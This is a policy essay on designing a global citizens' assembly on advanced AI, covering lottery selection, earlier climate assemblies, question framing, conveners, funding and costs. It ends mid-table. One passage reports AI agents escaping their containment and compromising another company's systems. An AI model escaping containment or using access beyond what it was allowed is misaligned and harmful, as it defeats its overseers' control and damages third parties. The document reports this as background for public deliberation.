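# Designing a global citizens' assembly on advanced AI

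## What a global citizens' assembly is and what has been tried

A global citizens' assembly on advanced AI is a proposed gathering of ordinary people, drawn by lottery from the world's population, who would learn about the most capable AI systems and recommend how humanity should handle them. Nobody has yet held one. Judging by two global assemblies on other subjects, one on climate in 2021 and one on food and climate in 2026, about a hundred people would meet by video call for 40 to 70 hours over two or three months. If organisers drew them strictly in proportion to population, about 18 would live in India, 17 in China and 4 in the United States, and hardly any would work in technology. They would hear and question experts, talk in small groups with facilitators and interpreters, and vote on written recommendations to governments, the United Nations and the companies that build the systems.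 "Advanced AI" covers today's leading general-purpose systems and their expected successors, including systems that may exceed human ability.

### Lotteries, assemblies and polls

The lottery is called sortition, or civic lottery. A simple draw of a hundred names can easily be unrepresentative, and people who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who decline. Organisers therefore usually work in two stages (Bummel, Curato and colleagues, 2025, *Global Citizens' Assemblies*). They send out invitations at random, then draw the final group from those who accept so that it matches the population on traits such as age, gender and occupation. Setting targets for those traits is called stratification. It reduces self-selection bias but doesn't eliminate it, because people who distrust the whole exercise never enter the pool.

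A mini-public is any group that organisers select in this way, inform, and ask to deliberate on a public question. Deliberation has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Bummel and colleagues contrast it with debate, in which people try to win, whereas people who deliberate stay open to changing their minds and work with the others.

A citizens' assembly is a kind of mini-public, usually of 50 to 200 people, who meet over several weeks and agree on written recommendations. Ireland convened one on abortion before its 2018 referendum, and the members of France's climate convention sent their government 149 proposals. In November 2025, the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL convened a smaller assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who wrote 20 proposals on AI (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

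Like a citizens' assembly, a deliberative poll gives a random sample of people briefing materials, small-group discussions and experts to question. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the format in the late 1980s to measure how participants' views change. Organisers survey them before and after the discussion and publish the difference. Participants don't draft a text or have to agree. Because each person gives up only a few hours or days, organisers can include far more people. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay by Landemore from August 2026, cites the forums that Meta ran on this model. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in 2022, and more than 1,000 people took part in each of two later forums on generative AI.

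The difference in size affects what each format can show. If the participants were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about one percentage point for 6,500 people and about ten for 100. A vote of 55 to 45 in a global assembly would therefore be poor evidence of what the world thinks. The case for listening to an assembly has to rest mostly on the quality of its reasons and on the fact that people with very different lives could agree to the same text.

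### Why people want one for AI

The case for an assembly on AI begins with who makes the decisions now. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, objects that a handful of companies and a couple of governments are deciding for everyone. She cites a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. The statement mentioned the public only as the beneficiary. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a white paper from the same summer, which argues that international meetings on AI have excluded much of the world, and that rules made without the people they affect will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash.

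Another argument for a global assembly concerns the race between AI developers. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, compares the leading labs and the governments in Washington and Beijing to hunters after a stag. The hunters can catch the stag, which would feed them for days, only if they all hold their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but will do so only after losing faith in the others. On this view, the labs and governments would each do better by slowing down together, but they lack assurance that the others will keep to the bargain. Landemore and Tang think that assurance requires independent verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. They propose that a citizens' assembly could help if it reflects humanity's diversity and is independent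 of labs and national governments.

This second argument requires much more of an assembly than the first. An assembly has to be reasonably representative to give people a say, but to reassure rivals it has to persuade the rivals themselves. Neither of the two global assemblies so far has tested whether it can do that.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies disagree about the role a global one should play. Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early proposal for a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (2023). By August 2026 Landemore feared that time was too short to begin with a global assembly, and proposed ending with one instead. AI models would first consult very large numbers of people and produce an interim draft within months. Participants in a live online deliberation would then test and correct it. Local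 and national assemblies would follow wherever possible, and a concluding global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a much stronger Global AI Assembly, as the international structure through which the public would set the rules for AI, direct its goals, share its wealth and hold governing stakes in powerful AI companies. In January 2025 DemocracyNext, which itself promotes citizens' assemblies, was more sceptical of the several proposals then circulating for a global assembly on AI, and argued for building public engagement locally and regionally.

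### From a theory to two assemblies

The idea of a global citizens' assembly came from political theory and initially had nothing to do with AI. In *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly*, Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz (2011) responded to a widely shared complaint that global governance has a democratic deficit. One prominent remedy was a popularly elected global assembly, in effect a world parliament. They accepted the basic reasons for global democracy behind that plan but saw no need to assume that it must copy the electoral systems of developed liberal democracies. They proposed assemblies of ordinary citizens from all the world's countries, who would deliberate without standing for election. They wanted such assemblies to be explored as a complement to existing international institutions, not as the solution.

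In 2020 the philosopher Michael Vlerick gave the proposal a firmer rationale in *Towards Global Cooperation*. He argued that problems that need global policy are typically problems of cooperation, in which each party is tempted to leave the burden to others, and that an assembly of citizens would be more likely to take a long view in the interest of the whole. Landemore and Tang's stag hunt is a milder problem of the same kind, because nobody in a stag hunt gains by deserting a group that holds together.

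On 26 September 2009 the Danish Board of Technology, which runs public consultations on science, coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met in groups of roughly a hundred, received the same information and voted on the same questions ahead of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. Another round, in June 2015 before the Paris conference, involved about 10,000 people in 76 countries. Because everyone answered the same questions, the organisers could compare countries. But participants talked only with people from their own country and never had to reach agreement across borders. They also had just one day and chose mainly among answers that the organisers had written.

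The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis (the 2021 Global Assembly) brought people from different countries into the same discussions. This account draws mainly on Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' own summary. Ninety-nine members, one fewer than planned, met online from 7 October to 18 December 2021 for 20 sessions totalling 68 hours, and 98 stayed to the end. The organisers found them through a lottery of points on the world map. They came from 49 countries and spoke 39 languages, according to i4Policy's *Global Assembly*, a page by one of the founding groups. The members were asked how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", and they responded with the People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. They presented a first version on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, then followed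 the conference online, revised the text and ratified it by majority vote on the last day of the assembly. Its seven points include support for the Paris Agreement, a division of responsibility according to countries' and companies' means and past contributions, a human right to a clean environment, legal protection of nature against "ecocide", and climate education in schools. About 1,300 other people in at least 41 countries joined community assemblies, which were self-organised events lasting three to eight hours. These used the same learning materials but did not select participants by lottery.

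The Global Assembly on Food and Climate, or 2026 Food and Climate Assembly, followed a little over four years later. It ran from 17 January 2026 (Bürgerrat, *Climate and food from a global perspective*, 2026) to 14 March (Mehr Demokratie's page of the same title). Its 105 members spent 42 hours in online discussion. They came from 60 countries and territories according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, or "more than 60" according to another of the organisers' pages. The organisers asked what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone is nourished and the causes and effects of climate change are addressed. The members agreed on 22 Calls to Action. Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisers, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that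 each call won at least 85% support, which is presumably what the organisers mean by "consensus". One call would tie at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practice, and another would protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming.

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the assemblies and want more of them. That hardly matters for dates, hours and attendance, and those facts show that a randomly recruited group from every part of the world can meet, stay to the end and produce an agreed text. In *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Mellier and Wilson (2023) recall that the vast majority of the expert advice they received before 2021 was that it could not be done. In the foreword to the academic evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), Dryzek wrote that in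 a decade the idea had gone from the conjecture of a few theorists to a working event, though one with serious faults. The later assembly's text also appears more usable than the earlier Declaration. Much of the Declaration consists of principles that a government could endorse without changing anything, while the later text includes a three-quarters rule for subsidies that a minister would either meet or miss.

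It is less certain how far the precedent applies to AI. Both assemblies dealt with climate, so organisers could draw on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and aim their work at a yearly negotiating conference. International institutions for AI are much newer. The UN did not hold its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups, until July 2026.

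### No global assembly on AI so far

As of December 2026, nobody has convened a global citizens' assembly on AI or announced a date for one. Global Citizens' Assembly, the organisation behind the 2026 assembly on food and climate, would be an obvious candidate to run it, but its *Global assemblies* page features only the food and climate assembly.

The most active effort is a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Iswe Foundation. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become a regular part of international decision-making on AI. In July 2026, its stated goal was to have hundreds of community assemblies feed into the next UN Global Dialogue, but the next steps had no dedicated budget. In September 2026, it was working on the community assemblies, holding workshops online and in the United States to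 design a toolkit that local groups could use to run their own discussions. Connected by Data (2026), the British organisation that serves as the campaign's interim secretariat, lists a September 2024 set of options for a global assembly on AI among the work the campaign builds on.

These community assemblies could reach many more people than a single global one. But unless organisers select participants by lottery, the assemblies attract whoever chooses to come, and participants talk only with people from their own area, as in World Wide Views. They would complement a global assembly but could not replace it.

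The campaigners are also aiming for the next summit in the international series on AI, which will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The 2026 assembly took eight weeks from first session to last. An AI assembly on the same timetable would have to open by late April 2027 to report to the summit. Before then, someone would have to convene it, pay for it, choose its question and recruit a hundred people from around the world.

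## Choosing the question, the convener and the funder

Before drawing names, organisers have to choose a question, a convener and a funder, and each choice limits the others. A government that convenes an assembly will want a question it can act on, and a company that pays for one has an interest in which questions the assembly leaves out.

### Tasks that suit an assembly

People who want the public involved in AI governance may have any of four jobs in mind: stating the values that should guide decisions, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing the response to an emergency, or reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. These jobs would require very different things of a hundred people who meet by video call for two or three months.

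In August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Someone had to find out quickly how the agents got out. Assembly members could follow a good explanation of the incident, but producing one requires specialists who can read system logs. Those specialists would finish before an assembly had recruited its members. Describing an unrepaired weakness to a hundred members and their interpreters could also help others exploit it.

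Choosing the emergency response raises the same problem of speed. But an assembly could decide in advance when a developer must stop, whom it must tell, and who may let it start again. Officials would then act fast within rules the public helped write. This works best inside a country, where a parliament can turn the rules into law. No international body can order an AI developer to stop, so a global assembly's rules would bind only the governments and companies that adopted them.

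Stating values suits an assembly much better. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a system escapes control, but that expertise doesn't settle whether people in Lagos or Lima should bear the risk in return for faster medical progress. The answer also isn't needed within days. But values are hard to separate from facts. How much risk people should accept depends partly on the size of the risk and of the benefit, and specialists disagree about both. An assembly might also produce platitudes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* already says that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and few developers would object if an assembly agreed. Organisers can reduce this danger by asking for conditions and trade-offs. There is some precedent for ordinary people going beyond general principles, since France's climate convention started from a target for cutting emissions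 and worked out measures for reaching it fairly.

An assembly reviewing what institutions did would work like a jury. The events are over, so members can take their time judging whether OpenAI paused for long enough or told the right people. But they would need the company's records and someone with the power to obtain them. They would also need standards set before the incident, or they would be judging the company by rules it could not have known. A single assembly that wrote those standards would have dissolved before there was anything to review. The realistic task for a first global assembly is therefore to state values, including limits on emergency action, and leave review to a later assembly.

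### Five templates and the decisions they could influence

The right form also depends on whom the organisers hope to influence. Connected by Data's September 2024 options paper set out five templates for global deliberation on AI. Davies presented them in *OpenGovHub discussion* as ways to engage different sources of power over AI. The right-hand column below is partly inferred, because Davies's short descriptions are clearer about what each template would produce than about who would receive it.

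| Template | How it would work | Whose decisions it could mainly influence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels meet before a summit or scientific report, and public delegates carry their views to it | Governments at the summit and the scientists who advise them |
| Global assembly | An independent assembly, chosen by lottery across countries, works alongside self-organised community assemblies | Policymakers, and the public through a "cultural wave" that changes how people talk about AI |
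| Distributed dialogue | Partner organisations run local dialogues on a common plan and combine the findings in a global report | Local institutions that the partners can reach |
| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms gather views from large numbers of people, through both open and targeted recruitment | AI companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | An expert group with a budget pays existing deliberative bodies to take up AI | The institutions to which those bodies already report |

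The commissioning body would least resemble a new assembly. Davies gives the example of a standing citizens' assembly on climate change, which could consider the environmental effects of AI if the expert group supplied money and specialists.

The global assembly has the least definite recipient of the five. It is independent, but much of its influence is expected to come through public opinion, which changes slowly and for many reasons at once. A deliberative review has an obvious recipient and a date, but it works to somebody else's agenda. Only the heads of the leading developers and the governments that can regulate them, above all those in Washington and Beijing, could act on an answer about the most capable systems. An assembly on that subject would do well to arrange a date to report to these decision-makers, as a review does, while keeping its own lottery and its independence.

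### Turning the dispute over limits into a question

In late 2026 the leading developers began to argue about how fast AI should advance. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported.

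On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

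They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, then average −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is the model's loss, and *e* raised to that power is its perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agreed not to go below.

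Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, on text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan argued that perplexity therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He also has a somewhat different priority, which is to prevent AI systems from improving their own successors without human oversight.

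In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov quantified part of this objection using open models, whose developers publish their weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carried over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

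A convener who had followed all this might be tempted to ask the assembly:

*At what level of perplexity should AI developers agree to stop?*

This would be a poor question. It assumes that there should be a limit, that perplexity is the right way to set it, and that the developers are the ones to agree on it. Members could spend most of their sessions learning about training losses and still be less able to choose the number than Kaplan or Pachocki. And the people who care most about the outcome, whether they want a ban on superintelligence or no limit at all, could not give their answer. A workable version would be:

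*On what conditions, if any, should developers be allowed to build AI systems that far exceed human ability?*

The words "if any" matter because they leave room for members who would never allow it, while members who want no special conditions can also say so. Five sub-questions would give the groups something definite to work on:

1. Which benefits would people be willing to wait longer for, and how long, in return for a lower risk of losing control?
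2. Should limits apply to how capable a system is compared with people, to its role in building further AI systems, or to both?
3. What should a developer have to show before going past a limit, and how sure should everyone be that it is true?
4. Who should check the evidence, and who should be able to refuse permission?
5. What should happen to a developer or country that goes ahead anyway, and who should bear the costs of waiting?

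The developers have left several of these open. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's *governance of superintelligence* also said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. An assembly could be one such mechanism.

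Specialists would still choose the measure, but members could tell them what it has to achieve. If an expert explained Ivanov's estimate, some members might reply that a limit that allows half the progress to continue is not a real limit. Others might think that having twice as much time to prepare would be well worth it. They would be disagreeing about how much safety they want and what they would give up for it, which a hundred people from different countries could usefully debate.

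Before the lottery, organisers could test the question's wording on Altman, Kaplan, a campaigner for a ban and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the wording kept any of them from answering honestly, it would need another draft.

### Breadth and control of the agenda

The workable question still leaves out most of what people worry about in AI, including jobs, surveillance, weapons and children's use of chatbots. The main reason to keep it so narrow is lack of time. If an assembly meets for 60 hours and spends 20 of them on learning, the remaining 40 allow eight hours for each of the five sub-questions. Fifteen topics would get less than three hours each, with members talking through interpreters. The 2026 Food and Climate Assembly may have made more definite demands partly because its subject was somewhat narrower, although its organisers could also learn from the first assembly.

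A narrow question gives power to whoever writes it. A member whose brother has just lost a call-centre job may think superintelligence is the wrong subject, and people in countries without a leading AI developer may care more about access to AI than about limits on it. Curato and colleagues, who evaluated the 2021 global assembly on climate, recommended that future assemblies make agenda-setting more democratic. They also had reason for concern about the range of views in the discussions, where most statements called for fairer and more urgent climate action and relatively few challenged economic growth or doubted climate change. They pointed to the experts' role in setting the limits of discussion. The assembly's question may also have contributed, since it asked how humanity could address the crisis and so assumed that there was one.

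As a compromise, the convener could fix the main question and let others shape the rest. Community assemblies could propose sub-questions in the months beforehand. Members could then amend the list in their opening week, once they knew enough to see what was missing, and reserve perhaps a tenth of their time for matters the convener had not foreseen. The convener should also promise to publish any recommendation that falls outside the question, because members could otherwise find out only at the end that they had answered the wrong one.

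### One assembly or a standing body

If organisers had opened an assembly in early September 2026 on whether AI developers should slow down, and it had reported in November, its answer would have come late, even if it was wise. By then, the head of Anthropic would have publicly said yes, OpenAI would have paused some of its work, and the dispute would have shifted to how developers should slow down and by what measure.

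A standing body could take up new questions as they arose and review what governments and companies did with its earlier answers. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024) announced a workshop on options for AI at an Oxford conference on establishing such a body. The argument for making it permanent was that it could give citizens a sustainable and legitimate voice in global governance.

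A permanent assembly has its own dangers, because members who serve for years become insiders whom lobbyists can get to know, and permanent staff have to keep their funders content. The case for a lottery rests partly on members going home afterwards. A small permanent secretariat could avoid most of these problems by holding a new lottery every year and bringing back a few former members to explain their reasoning to the next group. The first assembly could test this arrangement if its convener set aside money at the start to recall the members after six months and examine the responses.

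Careful drafting also helps a recommendation last. One that names a benchmark score may be obsolete within a year. The assembly could instead recommend that no developer go past a limit until outside inspectors confirm that people can still monitor the system. That recommendation would still apply if the measure changed, or even if a different company took the lead.

### Four possible conveners

An invitation from the United Nations would have the widest legitimacy, and the UN now has a regular meeting on AI where the results could be presented. But its broad membership includes states that are home to AI developers or that dislike the idea of unelected citizens advising them, and these states would want a say in the wording of the question and the choice of experts. This would probably delay the assembly or lead to a question too mild for anyone to object to the answer.

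A group of states could move faster. Switzerland, which will host the AI summit in June 2027, could invite countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia to convene an assembly with it. The group could contribute money and promise in writing to answer each recommendation. But governments outside the group could dismiss the result as the work of a bloc, particularly if all its members were close allies of the United States or all were close partners of China. A change of government in a member state could also end that state's promise.

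Civil society organisations have the best record, because they led both global assemblies so far. They can start without waiting for a diplomatic agreement, and they don't build AI systems. But they have no leverage over anyone in power. They set the question for the 2021 assembly, so no government owed the members an answer, and Curato and colleagues found that connecting the assembly to COP26 showed how hard it was to influence the negotiations.

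AI developers, unlike the others, could carry out some recommendations immediately. They understand their systems, and Meta has already shown that a company can pay for large-scale deliberation. But their own conduct is in question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that a race driven by commercial incentives can make AI's dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

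A common limit might be justified and still favour whoever was ahead when it took effect. If an assembly recommended such a limit at the leading developer's invitation, it would look like a public relations exercise, however well its members had reasoned. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend on choices by the people who build AI and by "the societies that govern it". If that is right, the builders shouldn't also set the terms on which societies consider the matter.

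If the assembly is mainly meant to give people a say, any of the first three conveners might do. If it is meant to reassure rivals that others will hold back, as Landemore and Tang hope, neither a developer nor the American or Chinese government can convene it alone, because the other side would have no reason to trust it. The best arrangement is probably for a civil society group to run the assembly at the written invitation of several states from different regions. The states would take on a duty to respond, and the organisers would keep control of the lottery, the briefing and the text.

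### Who oversees the organisers

A convener's independence from governments and companies doesn't make it accountable to anyone. In 2021 a Central Circle of ten people, representing the founding organisations, was responsible for strategy, development and administration. Below it, a delivery team handled the practical work, and regional organisations looked after clusters of Community Hosts, the local groups that recruited and supported members. One member of the Central Circle described the work as "building the plane while you're flying it". This was understandable, since nobody had done it before, but it meant that the people in charge were deciding their own powers as they went.

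Outsiders could advise the project through two bodies. A committee of nine experts guided the learning materials, and another body gave the Central Circle input on design, impact and fundraising. Nicole Curato, who chaired the second body, later led the evaluation, and Curato's university research centre was one of the founding partners. The evaluators had no part in designing the project or making its decisions, and they wrote frankly about its faults. Still, people with some connection to the project wrote its main public assessment, and they published it a year and a half after the last session.

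Curato and colleagues wanted future organisers to clarify who was responsible for what, who answered to whom and who exercised oversight. They also recommended sharing the power to design this structure with Community Hosts and other partners, and suggested that the central group's composition might mirror that of the members. The location lottery had followed the distribution of the world's population, so it spread members across rich and poor countries roughly in proportion to their populations. No comparable procedure governed the choice of the organisers, who had come together as founders.

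An assembly on AI will quickly be accused of bias, so it needs a board that can overrule its organisers. The board might have nine people, none of whom works for or holds shares in an AI developer. The organisers could draw two or three of them by lot from the members of earlier citizens' assemblies. The board should approve the question, the budget and the list of experts, hear complaints from assembly members and staff, and publish its decisions. It should also record at the start what the assembly is trying to change. The organisers of the 2021 assembly changed their aims for impact over the first year. The evaluators called this "shifting goalposts" and saw a need to clarify how much the assembly was meant to achieve.

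### What it would cost

National assemblies give a first but very uncertain idea of the cost. France's climate convention had a budget of about €5.4 million for 150 members, or €36,000 each. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned, had £520,000 for 108 members, or about £4,800 each. The French members met in Paris for more weekends and had much more support, but the gap of more than six times per person is still a reason not to trust any single figure.

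The estimate below is for a global assembly that takes a year to prepare, hold and follow up. It assumes 60 hours of online sessions, slightly fewer than in 2021. Groups have five members, a facilitator and a notetaker, much as in 2021, and the figure of 40 languages for 100 members also comes from that year. The figure of 80 languages for 1,000 members is an assumption, as are all the prices, staff numbers and lump sums.

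| Item, in thousands of US dollars | Assumption | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Payments to members | 60 hours at $15 | 90 | 900 |
| Community Hosts | $4,000 per member for recruitment, equipment, connection and support | 400 | 4,000 |
| Interpreters | For four members in five, 60 hours at $40 | 192 | 1,920 |
| Facilitators and notetakers | 120 paid hours each, including preparation, at $30 | 144 | 1,440 |
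| Written translation | 40,000 words at $0.15, into 40 or 80 languages | 240 | 480 |
| Briefing materials and experts | Lump sum | 200 | 300 |
| Core staff | 12 or 25 people at $70,000 | 840 | 1,750 |
| Meeting platform and data security | Lump sum | 100 | 300 |
| Board and outside evaluation | Lump sum | 200 | 300 |
| Presenting and following up the results | Lump sum | 200 | 300 |
| Reserve | 15% of the above | 391 | 1,754 |
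| **Total** | | **2,997** | **13,444** |

On these assumptions, an assembly of 100 would cost about $3 million, and one of 1,000 about $13.4 million. Ten times the members would cost about four and a half times as much, because the staff, the briefing and the board don't grow in proportion. The estimates for core staff and Community Hosts, the two largest items in the smaller assembly, are the most uncertain. If both items cost half as much as assumed, the totals would fall to about $2.3 million and $10 million. If both cost twice as much, the totals would rise to about $4.4 million and $20 million.

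The extra $10 million would buy a more precise measure of opinion, with a margin of error of about three percentage points at best, instead of ten. But 200 small groups, instead of 20, would have to agree on one text. A convener who mainly wants precision could hold a deliberative poll instead. For written recommendations, 100 members look like better value, and the money saved could pay for a second assembly a year or two later.

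### Money from AI developers

A leading AI developer could easily cover the assembly's full three-million-dollar cost. That is a large sum for most organisations that run assemblies, and organisers short of money would be tempted to let a company pay it all.

The company could influence the outcome without bribing anyone. It could fund an assembly on how chatbots should behave but not one on whether to build the next model. It could ask for a launch date that suited its announcements. Organisers who hoped for a second grant might soften a briefing or leave out a hostile expert without being asked. Members would be unlikely to notice, because they wouldn't know what the organisers had left out.

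To limit any one funder's influence, several could pay into a common fund, each contributing no more than perhaps a fifth of the total. They would pay before the board chose the question and could not withdraw the money. The organisers would publish every funding agreement and accept no other work from AI developers for two years after the assembly. Climate Assembly UK is a partial model, since Parliament paid £120,000 of its budget and two foundations paid the rest. But foundations have their own interests, and some that fund work on AI draw their wealth from technology companies, so the same cap and disclosure should apply to them.

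For a question about limits on AI development, these precautions would probably not be enough. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a fifth of the budget and the assembly then favoured a limit that their Chinese rivals had not yet reached. Officials in Beijing, the audience the assembly most needed, could dismiss the result by pointing to the list of donors, even if the money had not influenced it. Organisers should therefore refuse voluntary gifts from developers for an assembly on this question. Governments could still make the industry pay through a levy on every developer above a certain size, since a company that has no choice about paying can't attach conditions or threaten to stop. No levy exists for this purpose, so states and foundations would have to fund an assembly that must open by April 2027.

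## Selecting the members by lottery

A global assembly can't draw its members from a single list, because no register of the world's population exists. Organisers of national assemblies often invite people from an official list or dial random phone numbers. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly instead drew locations by lottery, then looked for people near them. Official lists would also have left gaps, because censuses and electoral registers are less likely to include refugees, migrants, nomads and homeless people, according to *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), an entry in Participedia, an online database of public participation.

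### How the 2021 lottery worked

In the summer of 2021 the organisers used a NASA database of population density to draw 100 points on the world map. A crowded district was more likely to receive a point than an empty one of the same size. They also capped each country's number of points, streamed the draw live and published the code. China and India each received 18 points and the United States received 5. The full list, in Curato and colleagues' evaluation, covers 49 countries, and no country has more points than its percentage of the world population, rounded up. Without the cap, India could easily have received 12 points or 24.

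Next, the organisers needed a Community Host near each point. They published an open call, asked their professional contacts and cold-called local organisations such as libraries, sports clubs and faith groups. Under Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts*, each host had to find four to six people willing to take part, half of them men and half women, by 8 September. Hosts were supposed to approach people in the street or knock on doors. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers chose these methods because they would work anywhere and would not favour people with a mobile phone or a formal address.

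The hosts recruited 675 candidates in all. The organisers then held a second lottery, taking one candidate from each point so that the group would match the world's population on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. Education also served as a rough measure of social and economic position.

This procedure left the hosts a lot of freedom. The lottery determined which part of the world a member came from, but a local organisation decided whom to ask, and candidates could live up to 200 kilometres from the point. A circle of that radius covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England.

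### How closely the members matched the world

On the traits that the organisers had chosen, the match was good.

| Trait | Group | Target (%) | Members (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gender | Women | 49.6 | 50 |
| | Men | 50.4 | 49 |
| | Other or non-binary | no target | 1 |
| Age | Under 25 | 20.6 | 20 |
| | 25 to 39 | 30.1 | 31 |
| | 40 to 59 | 31.1 | 32 |
| | 60 and over | 18.1 | 17 |
| Schooling | None, or left before age 12 | 32.5 | 32 |
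| | Left at 12 to 19 | 51.5 | 47 |
| | Left at 20 or later | 16.0 | 21 |
| Is climate change a global crisis? | Yes | 58.9 | 60 |
| | No | 33.1 | 32 |
| | Don't know | 8.0 | 8 |

The largest gap is in schooling. People who had studied until age 20 or later held 21 seats instead of 16, probably because they were easier to recruit for a long series of online meetings. Still, the assembly included many people online survey panels rarely reach. Participedia reports that 35% of the members were not fully literate and that most earned less than $10 a day.

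The figures for climate attitudes are more doubtful. About a third of the members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions. The learning materials may have changed some minds, but the evaluators also blame the question. "Climate crisis" may not translate well, and a person can want strong action on climate change without calling it a crisis. Many members also felt they had known too little to answer meaningfully. Hosts had instructions to find four people who thought climate change was an emergency and two who didn't. Some struggled to find the two doubters and, with a deadline to meet, may well have settled for people who were unsure.

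### What changed in 2026

For the 2026 Food and Climate Assembly, the organisers kept the two lotteries but changed the rules. In September 2025 they drew 105 points, limited the number in each UN region as well as each country, and required the points to cover at least 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*. People in the countries most vulnerable to climate change had a slightly better chance of being selected. The 2021 lottery had missed Haiti, the Bahamas and all the Pacific islands, and Curato and colleagues had recommended ensuring that the worst-affected places were represented.

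The wider spread left the large countries with slightly fewer places. In 2021, 51 of the 100 points went to countries that already had one. With 105 members from 60 countries and territories, only 45 places went to those that already had a member.

Hosts also had to find more candidates, five to ten each, and the search for hosts and candidates could run from September to December. In 2021 a host who began work at the start of August had less than six weeks. Regional organisations were responsible for finding the hosts. One of them, the British group Community Organisers, covered North America as well as the United Kingdom, according to its *Global Citizen’s Assembly* (2026).

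These rules are the obvious starting point for an assembly on AI. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (January 2026) reported that discussions on AI under the Global Citizens' Assembly would follow later that year, but no lottery for an AI assembly has been announced. The 2026 organisers needed about four months between drawing the points and opening the first session, so an AI assembly would have to draw its points by about the end of December 2026 to open by late April 2027.

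### Meeting the targets while keeping chances fair

Once hosts have assembled a pool of candidates, someone has to choose a group from it that meets every target. This is hard, and it conflicts with the idea that everyone in a lottery should have the same chance. If 100 people volunteer for 20 seats, 60 of them may be graduates even though graduates should get only five seats to match their share of the population. Each graduate then has a 5 in 60 chance of being chosen, or about 8%, while everyone else has a 15 in 40 chance, or about 38%. No method can avoid this difference without giving up the target.

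With several traits, though, a careless method can make the chances more unequal than they need to be. For example, suppose a panel of two is drawn from a pool of nine people and must contain one graduate and one non-graduate, and also one person from a city and one from the countryside. The panel must then pair either a city graduate with a rural non-graduate or a rural graduate with a city non-graduate. The table compares two methods of choosing.

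| Candidates | Number | Chance each, filling the scarcest group first | Chance each, raising the lowest chance |
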